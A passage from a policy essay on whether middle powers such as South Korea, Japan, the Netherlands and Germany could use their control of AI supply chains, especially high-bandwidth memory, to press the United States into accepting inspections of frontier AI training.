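The Carnegie study's four scenarios are based on this gap between the best models and cheaper ones (the "frontier premium") and on the speed of progress. The last column of the table applies the scenarios to a coalition that wants a central body.

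| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Consequence for a coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Supplies are worth most, but so is American access |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | More time to bargain, with members tempted to seek private deals |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Withheld access hurts less, but more developers need rules |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Members gain more from using AI than from confrontation |

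Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that a strong position in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable when AI threatens middle powers most. Chatham House similarly suggests that countries specialize in one part of the supply chain until others cannot do without it.

However, the Carnegie study is about leverage for securing continued access to American AI. A central body needs the United States to accept limits on its own laboratories, which is much more to ask. A country may also have to choose between using its leverage for access and using it for limits. If South Korea uses its memory chips to guarantee access for its companies, it has less left to bargain with over inspections.

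Great powers can make that choice harder. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* describes a strategy in which they attach conditions to AI exports and draw middle powers into exclusive deals. A draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August and cited by Brookings, applies a similar idea to the American-led Pax Silica. It would tell governments that they cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", though Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The immediate target was WAICO, but the wording could also cover a verification body founded by middle powers.

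Brookings advises middle powers against using supplies as a weapon, because this would invite a confrontation. It recommends that they make themselves harder to coerce by stockpiling advanced chips, making their software easy to move between cloud providers, and investing together. This would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. By comparison, five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

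*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends focusing on adopting frontier AI throughout government and the economy. That would make a country richer but probably also more reliant on foreign models. The Brookings programme could slowly make a coalition's threats more credible, since a country that can survive a cut-off has less reason to give in when threatened with one.

### Do companies now hold the decisive position?

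In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Newman (2026) argues that the middle-power strategy starts from a mistake, because private companies have become geopolitical actors in their own right. Governments depend on them for rockets, satellite networks and AI models, and companies now detect and stop some attacks that intelligence agencies used to handle. Newman notes that Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual economic output.

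That comparison exaggerates Nvidia's power. Market value is what investors would pay for all of the company's future profits, while economic output is what a country produces in one year. Shareholders also cannot pass laws. In June, a single government order stopped Anthropic from serving its customers, which also counts against the stronger form of the argument.

Newman is more convincing about knowledge and day-to-day control. Developers know what their unreleased models can do, and governments often have to ask them. Any threat to withhold supplies likewise depends on the factories and engineers of ASML, Samsung and TSMC. A government can forbid an export, but it needs the company's help to identify the final user of each shipment, and the company may prefer to protect its sales.

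A coalition of middle powers could deal with companies directly, for example by offering public contracts or reliable supplies to developers that accept independent testing. Washington could forbid a developer from sharing sensitive test results, but doing so would stop an American company from winning business abroad.

### A worked case: memory in exchange for inspections

Suppose South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany found a body to inspect the training of large AI models. They announce that, after one year, they will allow exports of high-bandwidth memory only for use in countries that have joined. South Korea controls most of the supply. The other three would make that supply harder to replace, since Micron makes much of its memory in Japan and Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines rely on German optics.

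The first step of the plan is feasible because four governments can sign a treaty, hire inspectors and change their export rules without American consent. The cost would be high. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung and SK hynix together sold about $16.3 billion of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the third quarter. They could recover some of the lost revenue by making more ordinary memory, which is also scarce. But American cloud companies buy ordinary memory too, so the switch would relieve some of the pressure on them.

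During the year's notice, American buyers would stockpile memory and pay Micron to expand, while Samsung and SK hynix would press Seoul for exemptions. Once the embargo began, AI developers could still train models on the processors they already had, so the embargo would slow their growth at first and only later take away their ability to compete.

Washington would probably respond early to an initiative by middle powers. Brookings expects that even a cautious one could lead the United States to threaten conditions on advanced chips, stricter cloud contracts, pressure through security relationships and tariffs under a national-security law. Washington could also offer each member a private exemption. Forethought, a research organization, argues that middle powers have leverage because America needs them against China. That need limits how much pressure Washington can apply, since a lasting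 break with South Korea or Japan would be a serious loss.

Suppose the embargo would do the United States 60 units of harm a year, and the administration thinks accepting inspections would do 100 in total. Refusing is the better choice if the embargo lasts one year, but not if it lasts two, because the harm then reaches 120. Now suppose each of the four members has an 80 per cent chance of holding out for the second year, independently of the others, and the embargo collapses if any of them gives in. The chance that all four hold out is only 41 per cent, so the expected harm from refusing is about 85, and the United States refuses. Accepting inspections would become the better choice only if each member were more than 90 per cent likely to hold out.

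South Korea is the plan's weakest point. Its memory chips make the embargo threat possible, but its security also depends most directly on the country it is threatening. The plan would most likely fail because South Korea backed out before the embargo did much damage.

American controls already limit China's access to advanced high-bandwidth memory, so the embargo would do China little harm while slowing the United States. China could praise the new body, stay outside it and expand its own memory industry. The United States would then have little reason to accept inspections, because the effectiveness of limits on frontier development depends mostly on the least restricted state. The coalition would need something else to withhold from China, such as servicing for the Dutch machines its chipmakers use. If the MATCH Act stopped that servicing first, the Netherlands could no longer threaten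 to withdraw it, and could offer to resume it in exchange for inspections only if Washington agreed.

The same embargo could win a smaller concession. If the United States lost only 30 by joining, it would do better to agree than to lose 60 from even one year of the embargo. The threat might be enough to secure a duty to report serious incidents, or to register large groups of AI chips.

Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a register in which each specialized AI chip has a unique identity and a recorded owner. South Korea and Taiwan could begin part of one themselves by requiring their manufacturers to record the buyer of every advanced component as a condition of export. Resale and smuggling would leave gaps, and the register could not show what anyone was training. But it would give a verification body a first estimate of where the world's AI computing power is, without an inspector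 entering an American or Chinese laboratory.
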